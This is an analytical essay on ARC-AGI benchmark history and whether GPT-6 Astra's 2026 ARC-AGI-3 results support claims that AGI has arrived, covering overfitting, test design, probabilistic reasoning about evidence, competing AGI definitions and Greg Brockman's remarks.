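Even a complete record of the test conditions doesn't show how the company trained the model. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% could reflect practice at one kind of game more than an ability to learn new things. AI systems have gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on both earlier ARC-AGI tests, which makes those tests useful evidence on this question.

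### o3 and ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the benchmark's 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates for these runs twice, because o3 had no public price at the time. In March 2025, it used the higher price of another OpenAI model and put the cheaper run at $200 per puzzle. At that price, the run would have cost $20,000, twice the limit it had to meet to qualify for the leaderboard. ARC Prize now lists $2,680 for the run that scored 75.7% and $456,000 for the one that scored 87.5%, or about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person cost about $5 per puzzle.

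The prices in the current table are still inconsistent. It lists $66,772 for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, ten times the $6,677 that Willison quoted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024). At the price used in the other rows, that run would cost about $8,900.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set. This was allowed, because the set is meant to teach the basic concepts behind the puzzles. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

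The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and OpenAI said it had not trained this one directly on ARC-AGI. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The comparison can't show how much of the drop from 75.7% came from the missing practice, because the released model also had less computing power available and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. At medium effort, it also returned no answer to 7 of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong.

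Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not think it was AGI. Even with the most computing power, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which he described as straightforward for people. He expected that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training. He would consider AGI reached when nobody could come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

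Methods without general intelligence have also scored well on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet noted that brute-force search could solve up to half of it, and that a large combination of competition entries that used little computing power scored 81% on the private puzzles. In 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 45%, according to ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's competition. This network, which cannot do most of what people use o3 for, scored slightly higher than the released o3 did at low effort, though perhaps on different puzzles.

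### The drop on ARC-AGI-2, and the recovery

AI systems scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, than on the older test. The new test was only slightly harder for people, who averaged 60%, compared with 64.2% on the older one (ARC Prize, 2025).

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, cheaper run | 75.7% | About 4% (estimated in March 2025) |
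| April 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not given | 37.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's launch post for Astra, and the others come from ARC Prize. The 4% is an estimate from partial results. ARC Prize guessed that the preview model might reach 15% to 20% with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle.

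ARC Prize had designed the new test to have this effect. It studied where AI reasoning systems failed, created puzzles around those weaknesses, and removed the kinds of puzzle that brute-force search had solved. The systems could usually find one rule that applied to the whole grid, but they struggled when several rules interacted or when the right rule depended on context. On the context-dependent puzzles, they tended to fixate on superficial patterns.

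Any system would do worse on a test built around its weaknesses, so the drop in o3's score probably exaggerates how narrow its abilities were. But people did almost as well as before, so the weaknesses were real, and they were hard to see from o3's 75.7% on the first test.

Eighteen months later, ARC-AGI-2 was close to saturation too. In OpenAI's table, five models from two companies score between 89.2% and 95.0%, far above the average tester. ARC Prize lists a human panel at 100%, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people solved each puzzle, in some cases only partly. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private set.

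High scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games either. Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles but only 7.8% on the semi-private games under the official harness, and memory loss explains only part of that gap. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the puzzles and 30.2% on the games.

### How a secret puzzle can stop being new

ARC Prize believes that practice helped models beat the first two ARC-AGI tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to provide this practice. A company has a model generate puzzles like the public ones and try to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The company then repeats the process with the improved model, and this can scale to millions of puzzles.

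A hidden puzzle might require the test-taker to find the largest shape, mirror it, and give it the colour of a dot in the corner. Even if nobody outside ARC Prize has seen this puzzle, it is hardly new to a model that has practised on a million generated puzzles. The model has probably mirrored many large shapes and copied many colours from corners, and may have done both in one puzzle. It has to recognise a familiar combination, while a person who has never seen the format has to work out the rule.

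Training on lookalike puzzles needs no leak, so keeping the hidden puzzles secret doesn't prevent it. ARC Prize also made ARC-AGI-2 more vulnerable to this method by closely matching the public and hidden puzzles. The match was meant to make scores on the two sets comparable, but it also made the public puzzles ideal practice material. When ARC Prize verifies an outside system on ARC-AGI-2, it checks that the public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other. A model trained on lookalikes could easily pass this check, because the practice would raise both scores.

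Competitors have openly trained on generated puzzles. NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model, which it trained on large amounts of generated data and then trained further during the test. The model scored 24%, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. Practice evidently helped, but with a small model and a tight budget it wasn't enough to bring the score close to the maximum.

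### What Gemini's colour names show

ARC Prize's most specific evidence about commercial models comes from testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of digits but didn't mention ARC-AGI or indicate that the digits stood for colours. Yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

Gemini is unlikely to have guessed the colours by luck, because a model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get two particular digits right about once in 90 tries. Gemini had almost certainly been trained on ARC material and associated it with grids in this format.

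That doesn't prove deliberate preparation. The public puzzles and their colour code are online, so a model could learn them from ordinary web data. The phrase doesn't show that Google generated lookalike puzzles, or that the model had seen any hidden ones. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle, because the model still has to work out the rule from the examples.

In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that overfitting was happening on both tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". It believed this was helping models but did not know by how much, and it still could not quantify the effect in *ARC Prize 2025*, the technical report it published a month later. Comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on ARC-style puzzles would measure the effect, but only the AI companies can easily run that experiment on their own models.

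### The defences in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize considers training on many generated lookalike games to be overfitting, and says it will discount the resulting gains on its official leaderboard "to the extent possible". ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data, so it relies heavily on the design of the games.

The foundation's paper describes the private games as deliberately unlike the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics and limited overlap. Copies of the public games should therefore be poor practice for them. There are also far fewer public examples to copy than in ARC-AGI-2, which had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones.

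The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game took 200 lines of code to solve and one 200-line program could solve both, the games were probably too similar.

An early contest had shown that keeping games hidden was not enough to ensure that the winner had general ability. In summer 2025, ARC Prize released three preview games and ranked entries on three hidden ones. The winner was StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. On the public game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned what was clickable. It scored 12.58% in the contest and finished 18 levels in 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*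 (2025).

StochasticGoose's method transferred to games its developers hadn't seen, but only because some of those games rewarded persistent trial and error. ARC Prize concluded that a few designs had been too easy to solve by random search. For the full test, it decided that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though tutorial levels can be easier. On the first level of ls20, one of the preview games, random play succeeds once in 355 attempts.

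The no-retention agreements between ARC Prize and the AI companies protect the semi-private games, but they don't stop a company from creating its own games in the same style.

ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. Anyone can train on the public games, so overfitting should raise public scores first. If the gap then narrows, ARC Prize treats this as a possible sign that the semi-private games have leaked or that models have overfitted to them.

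This warning sign works only if public scores start out higher than semi-private ones. In its testing policy, ARC Prize expects the semi-private scores to be higher for ARC-AGI-3. A leak of the semi-private set would then raise the higher score and widen the gap, so the warning sign should be the opposite of the one in the policy. If scores on both sets were near 100%, comparing them would show little either way.

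The policy and the foundation's paper disagree about which set is harder, and neither explains why. The new public games of 14 April 2026 might have made the public set harder, but the current version of the paper, dated 20 April, still calls the public games easier. Perhaps nobody updated that passage, or later test results changed ARC Prize's view. Human completion rates for both sets would show which is harder for people.

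### Did OpenAI train Astra on similar games?

ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't discuss the model's training data. OpenAI states in a footnote to its launch post that the two settings it changed for ARC-AGI-3 "do not specifically target" the benchmark. That statement covers only the harness, so it leaves open whether OpenAI trained Astra on the public games, on generated lookalikes, or on neither. OpenAI was more open about o3, disclosing the share of the public training set it had used.

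OpenAI had the opportunity to train Astra on the public games, though the available evidence shows only that this was feasible. The first preview games came out in July 2025, and all 25 public games were available from March 2026, more than five months before Astra's launch. The designers built their software to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, fast enough for a great deal of automated practice. The games also report when a player completes a level, which provides the automatic check this training needs.

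Either preparation or general ability could explain Astra's play. In its Provider Adapter run at "max", it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. Someone who had played hundreds of similar games would need fewer exploratory moves than a typical newcomer, and so would an exceptionally able newcomer.

Astra also wrote its notes in a compact shorthand. In the game s5i5, for example, "extend8 to3" was one step in a plan for resizing the coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize says Astra developed this notation during play, but the replays can't show whether it did or had learned something similar in training.

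Results on unrelated tests are more informative, because practice at grid games alone shouldn't raise scores everywhere. Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4% for Sol, and 0.84 on a test of transcribing string quartets, compared with 0.19 for Sol. But it scored only 0.4 points higher than Sol on LifeSciBench and 0.3 points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests.

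Astra made large gains in several areas, so game practice is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. The gains don't rule out separate preparation in each area, and OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments". But I don't think this is evidence of game practice, because training a model for office work is an ordinary part of making a product.

### Is practice an unfair advantage?

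People prepare for tests too. The testers in San Francisco had never seen these games, but most had presumably spent years using screens, solving puzzles and playing other games. A student who does past papers before an exam isn't cheating, and may learn the subject by doing them. It isn't clear why a model's practice should count against it.

Some preparation should raise a score by building general ability. If practice games taught Astra to test each control, record what changed and look for a likely goal, those habits would be useful in many unfamiliar situations. If the private games are as different from the public ones as the foundation claims in its paper, practice on copies of the public games would have helped mainly by teaching these habits.

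The amount of practice still matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person. A person who can play a new game after a lifetime of varied experience has shown something different from a model that needed a million games in the same format to practice on. RHAE doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only the actions taken during the test. Astra's efficiency score therefore measures how quickly it learned each game given its training, not how much experience it needed in total.

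OpenAI's Charter sets no limit on practice, but to count as AGI a system would still have to do most paid work better than people. Practice that helped only with grid games would not help it meet that requirement.

Preparation and real improvement seem to have happened together on the earlier tests. ARC Prize credits progress on those tests to the same advances in reasoning that made AI coding tools useful, but also thinks overfitting raised the scores.

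### Replacing the test

ARC Prize's main long-term defence against test preparation is to replace its tests about once a year. A new format makes some of the old practice useless, and a sharp drop in scores shows that the previous test left something unmeasured. The drop doesn't measure how far AI is from AGI, because the designers choose tasks that current systems do badly on.

AI systems took about five years to approach the top of ARC-AGI-1, at most 18 months for ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months for ARC-AGI-3. The times could have shortened because models became more general, or because companies became quicker at preparing for a new format.

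When ARC Prize launched the third version of ARC-AGI, it had already started on a fourth and had plans for a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026). It intended to release new versions annually over the next two years if AI progress justified them, but didn't commit to fixed dates. In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize didn't name a successor, but said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

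ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a program can check whether a player has won. Open-ended problems would be harder to turn into millions of automatically checked practice tasks, but also harder for ARC Prize to score.

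## What would make a test score evidence of general intelligence?

A high score supports a claim of AGI only if it reflects how well the system does the tasks on the test, the system's skill at those tasks comes from an ability that also works elsewhere, and that ability is broad enough to meet a definition of AGI. Harnesses and lucky runs mainly affect whether the score reflects the model's own skill. Practice can produce real skill that doesn't carry over to other tasks.

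### Buying skill without intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can reach whatever level of skill they like at a task they know in advance, for example by building knowledge of the task into the system. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the machine nor what its engineers learned from it was useful for much beyond similar board games.

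The other way is to add training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table, a program that stores millions of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at a game that wasn't in the table.

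Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In outline:

```
                            skill reached × generalisation difficulty
intelligence  =  average of -----------------------------------------
                                 prior knowledge + experience
```

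The average covers a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Generalisation difficulty is high when the situations a system will face are very different from the ones it learned from. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game that is equally difficult for both, but the first needed 20 units of knowledge and practice and the second needed 2,000. The first system's result on that game is 100 times higher.

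Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, because the full formula measures information by the length of the shortest program that would do a task, and no general method can find that program. ARC-AGI-3's action count is a partial substitute, but it doesn't account for earlier training.

Chollet's definition is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet didn't present his definition as the only valid one, and he accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a company that wants its accounts done has little reason to care how much training the system needed.

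### How far does a skill extend?

Chollet ranks systems by how different a situation can be from earlier ones before they fail.

| Degree of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that leave no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that has checked every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photos |
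| Broad | Unforeseen situations across related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many domains | People |

He reserves "general intelligence" for the last row, and treats it as a matter of degree, not something a system either has or lacks.

A task can also be new to a system but familiar to its developer. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ puzzle and writes the method into a program. The program will then solve new puzzles of that type by following the engineer's reasoning. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires the situation to be new to both the system and its developer. Hidden games help to enforce this standard, but only to the extent that they differ from anything the developer could imitate.

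According to Chollet, tests on unseen levels of a known video game measure local generalisation. ARC-AGI-3 goes further because each hidden game has its own rules. But all the games share the same grid, controls and level structure, so even a perfect score is direct evidence only of broad generalisation. A test of extreme generalisation would have to include tasks that look nothing like these games.

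### Does the test measure what it is named for?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on one with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

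Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

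A test can have low validity even when every question is sound. AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model will handle large numbers.

Psychologists check a test's validity in several ways, and two of them are especially relevant to ARC-AGI-3. One is to ask whether the test covers all the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in small, turn-based worlds and deliberately excludes language and acquired knowledge, so it leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence.

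The other check is whether scores predict performance outside the test. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established this for the original ARC. He proposed large studies of people, followed by comparisons between AI systems' scores and their usefulness in the real world.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* offers some historical evidence, because scores on the first two tests rose as AI coding tools became useful. But most measures of AI rose over the same period. Stronger evidence would be that, among models released at about the same time, those with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores also learned unfamiliar work faster.

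### Why a good test for people can fail for machines

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern with a single factor of general intelligence, called *g*. Because of this correlation, a short puzzle test can reveal a fair amount about what else a person can do.

Chess shows why the same inference can fail for a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities such as memory, planning and study to learn it. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Allen Newell and others expected a chess machine to need these abilities too. Deep Blue didn't need them because its designers used fast search instead.

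Language models' scores also correlate across benchmarks, but possibly for a different reason than people's scores do. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant common factor that appeared to reflect model size. The factor disappeared once the analysis accounted for size separately. People's scores have no equivalent explanation, because people don't vary in size and amount of training data the way models do.

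Correlated scores therefore aren't enough to show that models have something like human *g*. Models could still have general ability, since making a model larger could itself make it more general.

Chollet's original case for ARC partly relied on the inference he had criticised. He expected a system with human-level skill at ARC to be useful for a wide range of tasks, because people's scores on similar tests predict their success elsewhere. He called this expectation "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's hopes for chess, but argued that ARC would block the shortcuts that had worked for chess, because every puzzle was new and developers would find it hard to generate more. Developers later generated puzzles in large numbers, and a tiny network that does nothing but solve ARC puzzles scored 45%.

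### What passing and failing show

Learning simple new games is plausibly necessary for AGI under ARC Prize's definition, because people can do it. A system that keeps failing to learn them under fair conditions is therefore probably not an AGI. But success doesn't show that a system is an AGI, because one that was good at learning grid games and little else could also succeed.

The "Einstein test" proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the opposite weakness. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reported. Passing would be impressive, but failing would be little evidence that a system lacks human-level intelligence, because almost every person would fail too.

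Real tests rarely meet either condition exactly, so it helps to use probabilities. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks, before seeing a model's score, that there is a 10% chance the model is an AGI. Suppose also that an AGI would reach 99% on the test with probability 0.95, and a non-general system would do so with probability 0.5.

Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 would be AGIs, and 95 of those would reach a score of 99%. Of the other 900, 450 would reach it too. So 95 of the 545 high scorers, or about 17%, would be AGIs. The high score raises the observer's estimate that the model is an AGI only from 10% to about 17%.

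If a non-general system had only a 0.05 chance of reaching 99%, 45 of the 900 would do so, and the AGIs would be 95 of the 140 high scorers, or about 68%. The AGIs do equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how easily other systems can get the same score.

In both cases, a score below 99% is evidence against AGI. Only 5 of the 100 AGIs would score that low, compared with 450 or 855 of the other systems, so the observer's estimate of the probability that the system is an AGI would fall from 10% to about 1% or less.

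A system without general intelligence can still score highly if a harness helps it, if it was prepared for the test, or if the test is narrow. The table adds these reasons one at a time, with made-up probabilities.

| Ways a non-general system could reach 99% | Chance that it does | Chance that a high scorer is an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Luck or an unknown shortcut | 0.05 | 68% |
| Also, the harness does some of the hard steps | 0.10 | 51% |
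| Also, it has practised on similar tasks | 0.30 | 26% |
| Also, the test covers only a narrow range of skills | 0.50 | 17% |

Even if nobody had prepared for the test, its narrow scope would still be a problem. A system might quickly learn every new grid game but be unable to learn from a conversation or manage a month-long project.

A harness can also make failure less informative. Suppose it provides no memory, so that an AGI would reach 99% only half the time, while other systems would still reach it 5% of the time. A low score would then reduce the observer's estimate that the system is an AGI only from 10% to about 5.5%.

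The starting estimate matters too. An observer who began at 50% would end at 66% on the easier test and 95% on the harder one, while one who began at 1% would end at 2% and 16%, respectively. So two people can agree completely about a test and still disagree about whether a model that passed it is an AGI.

A pass is more informative when developers could not have prepared for the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, treats transfer from one ARC version to the next as the critical check. This check works properly only on models finished before the new version came out, because later models may have had practice on both.

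### Testing many abilities

A grid-game specialist would probably fail tests of hearing or social judgement, so a non-general system is less likely to pass every test in a broader set. Suppose each of ten tests gave evidence as weak as the easier test above, and passing one made neither general nor non-general systems more likely to pass another. Passing all ten would then raise the observer's estimate that a system is general from 10% to nearly 99%.

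Real tests aren't that independent. A larger model may do better on all ten, and a company can prepare for all ten in the same way, so each additional pass usually adds less evidence than it does in this calculation.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It proposes scoring an AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, with 100% meaning AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

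| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

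These scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026. They still show how little a single test can tell us. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. ARC-AGI-3 overlaps mainly with on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out unstated rules from feedback and accounts for only a tenth of the total score.

Critics have objected to how the scores are combined. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent, and questions giving memory storage the same weight as speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a simple average because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90%.

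This is a good reason not to read 90% as "nearly AGI". It doesn't undermine the definition, because a system can reach 100% only if it gets full marks in every ability.

Other objections concern what the ten abilities leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list omits six physical or sensory domains that are in the human theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out deliberately, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of a robot's sensors or limbs.

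Fixing the ten abilities in advance prevents a company from choosing only those its model is good at. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that a system could cover all ten areas without being able to cope with new conditions, since it could in principle prepare for each area separately. Chollet warned in 2019 that tests designed for people assume the test-taker hasn't practised, which is hard to enforce for machines.

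The 100% threshold may also be too strict. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but that would be no reason to doubt their general intelligence. Falling short on one ability is therefore weaker evidence against general intelligence than the definition implies.

Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach. Its 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, described stages of progress and treated capability and generality as separate dimensions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) then proposed a way to measure them. It lists ten faculties, including learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Evaluators would test each faculty with several hidden tasks and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

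The framework would produce a profile showing what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The scores aren't averaged, so a weakness in one faculty stays visible. But the paper's example profiles are all of hypothetical systems, so the framework doesn't yet show how close any real model is to general intelligence.

DeepMind says several faculties still lack good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to create tests for five of them, with results due in June 2026.

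Burnell and colleagues criticise both Chollet's and Hendrycks's approaches for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust human comparisons. They also caution that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do.

They are less careful about low scores. They think a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But if "lags behind" means scoring below the median, most people probably lag behind on something too. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them. The real share must be higher, because people's abilities are correlated. A system in the 45th percentile for attention would have an ordinary human weakness.

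The DeepMind framework has the harness problem too. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Are the goalposts moving?

People who think AGI has arrived, or is close, often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. The complaint is old. The writer Pamela McCorduck described an "AI effect", in which critics replied that a computer wasn't really thinking each time it learned to do something clever. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". The ARC-AGI series can look like an example. It has had three versions in less than seven years, and the foundation behind it describes the gap the tests measure as "definitionally a moving target".

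But a test can change while the definition behind it stays the same. ARC Prize's current definition of AGI is close to the account of intelligence that Chollet gave in a 2019 paper. He also listed the weaknesses of his first test there and suggested an interactive replacement that would score how much feedback a test-taker needed. ARC-AGI-3 follows much the same idea. Hassabis likewise says he has always defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

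The complaint still has some force. In 2019, Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks that normally require "human-level, human-like fluid intelligence". Models have since matched human testers on that version of ARC, and ARC Prize has responded by releasing harder tests and raising concerns about overfitting. Chollet had warned about shortcuts from the start, but someone who read his paper in 2019 could reasonably have expected success on ARC to be treated as stronger evidence of general intelligence.

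If failing a test would lower an observer's estimate of the probability that a model is an AGI, then by the rules of probability, passing it must raise that estimate. The increase may be small, as in the example where the estimate rose from 10% to 17%. Anyone who cited scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence against AGI therefore has to accept a score near 100%, under comparable test conditions, as at least some evidence for it.

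By Chollet's criterion, AGI is reached when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The ARC-AGI series of benchmarks could stop there. The criterion is difficult to prepare for because the next task could be about anything.

The criterion has problems too. Nobody can prove that no such task exists, so the answer depends on how hard people have looked for one. A system that was better than people at nearly everything could fail the criterion because of a single odd weakness.

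People also do poorly at some tasks. According to research that Chollet cites, they are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. A test designer who wanted to favor machines could keep finding tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people.

If a long, well-funded search found no task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for an AI system, that would be strong evidence of AGI under ARC Prize's definition. One strange failure would be much weaker evidence against it. Neither result would settle the question under OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, because most paid work isn't easy for an ordinary person without training.

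## Did GPT-6 Astra's results show that AGI had arrived?

Astra's results were strong evidence that it could learn small, unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people, but they didn't show that it met ARC Prize's or OpenAI's definition of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "Welcome to the AGI era" on the day the 99.9% score came out, and articles often mentioned both, but he didn't say that the results showed Astra was an AGI.

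### What Brockman said

At the briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, Fried reported. "I think we're there," he said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which took the quotation from the Washington Post. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quoted him predicting that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

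Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman saw computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person would, as a possible start of the "AGI era". Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected, and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the New Stack report that Siegler quoted. OpenAI put the 99.9% score near the top of its launch post, but the post's main text doesn't call Astra AGI.

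*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) described Brockman's claim as historical, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era. That differs from claiming that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. Brockman's later wording supports this reading. Within days he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The last model was presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official harness, so anyone willing to count Sol as the first AGI can't be relying on that test.

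Brockman's "I think we're there" is a claim about the present, so it can be checked against the definition of AGI that his own company has published, though nobody can check yet how people will look back on 2026.

### The case for Brockman

The best evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is how few actions Astra needed. According to ARC Prize, its Provider Adapter run at "max" used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level that takes the median successful player 40 actions, that would mean finishing in about 19.

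The score barely reflects how few actions Astra used, because level and game scores are capped. A model that exactly matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%, slightly more than Astra, which used about half as many actions as the baseline.

The baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. But the human testers had no incentive to save clicks, and would probably have used fewer if they had known their clicks were being counted.

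Astra also cost far more per game than the human testers. ARC Prize says most of the testers' fee paid for their time, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Astra needed less experience of a game than the typical successful player, and ARC Prize's definition of AGI is mainly about that kind of efficiency, but a human brain uses far less energy to play.

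This result surprised the designers, who had expected before the launch that action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, because even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods still need far more. With the leading models, ARC Prize found something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a model that has grasped a game's rules plays about as efficiently as a person.

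The designers made a prediction that favoured people, and it failed. That failed prediction deserves more weight than an explanation somebody came up with after seeing the scores. The pattern also suggests that most of the points Astra lost under the Standard harness came from games it never worked out or lost track of, and fewer from slow play.

### One of Astra's notes

The other part of the case is how Astra kept track of what it had learned. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that change the length and direction of coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote this:

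`9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`

ARC Prize explains that the note matches each operation to the position of its control. The 9 and the 14 are presumably colour numbers, and the minus and plus signs presumably mean "shorten" and "lengthen". If so, a click at column 39, row 4 shortens the mechanism with colour 9, a click at column 49, row 18 rotates something, and a click at column 59, row 11 lengthens the mechanism with colour 14.

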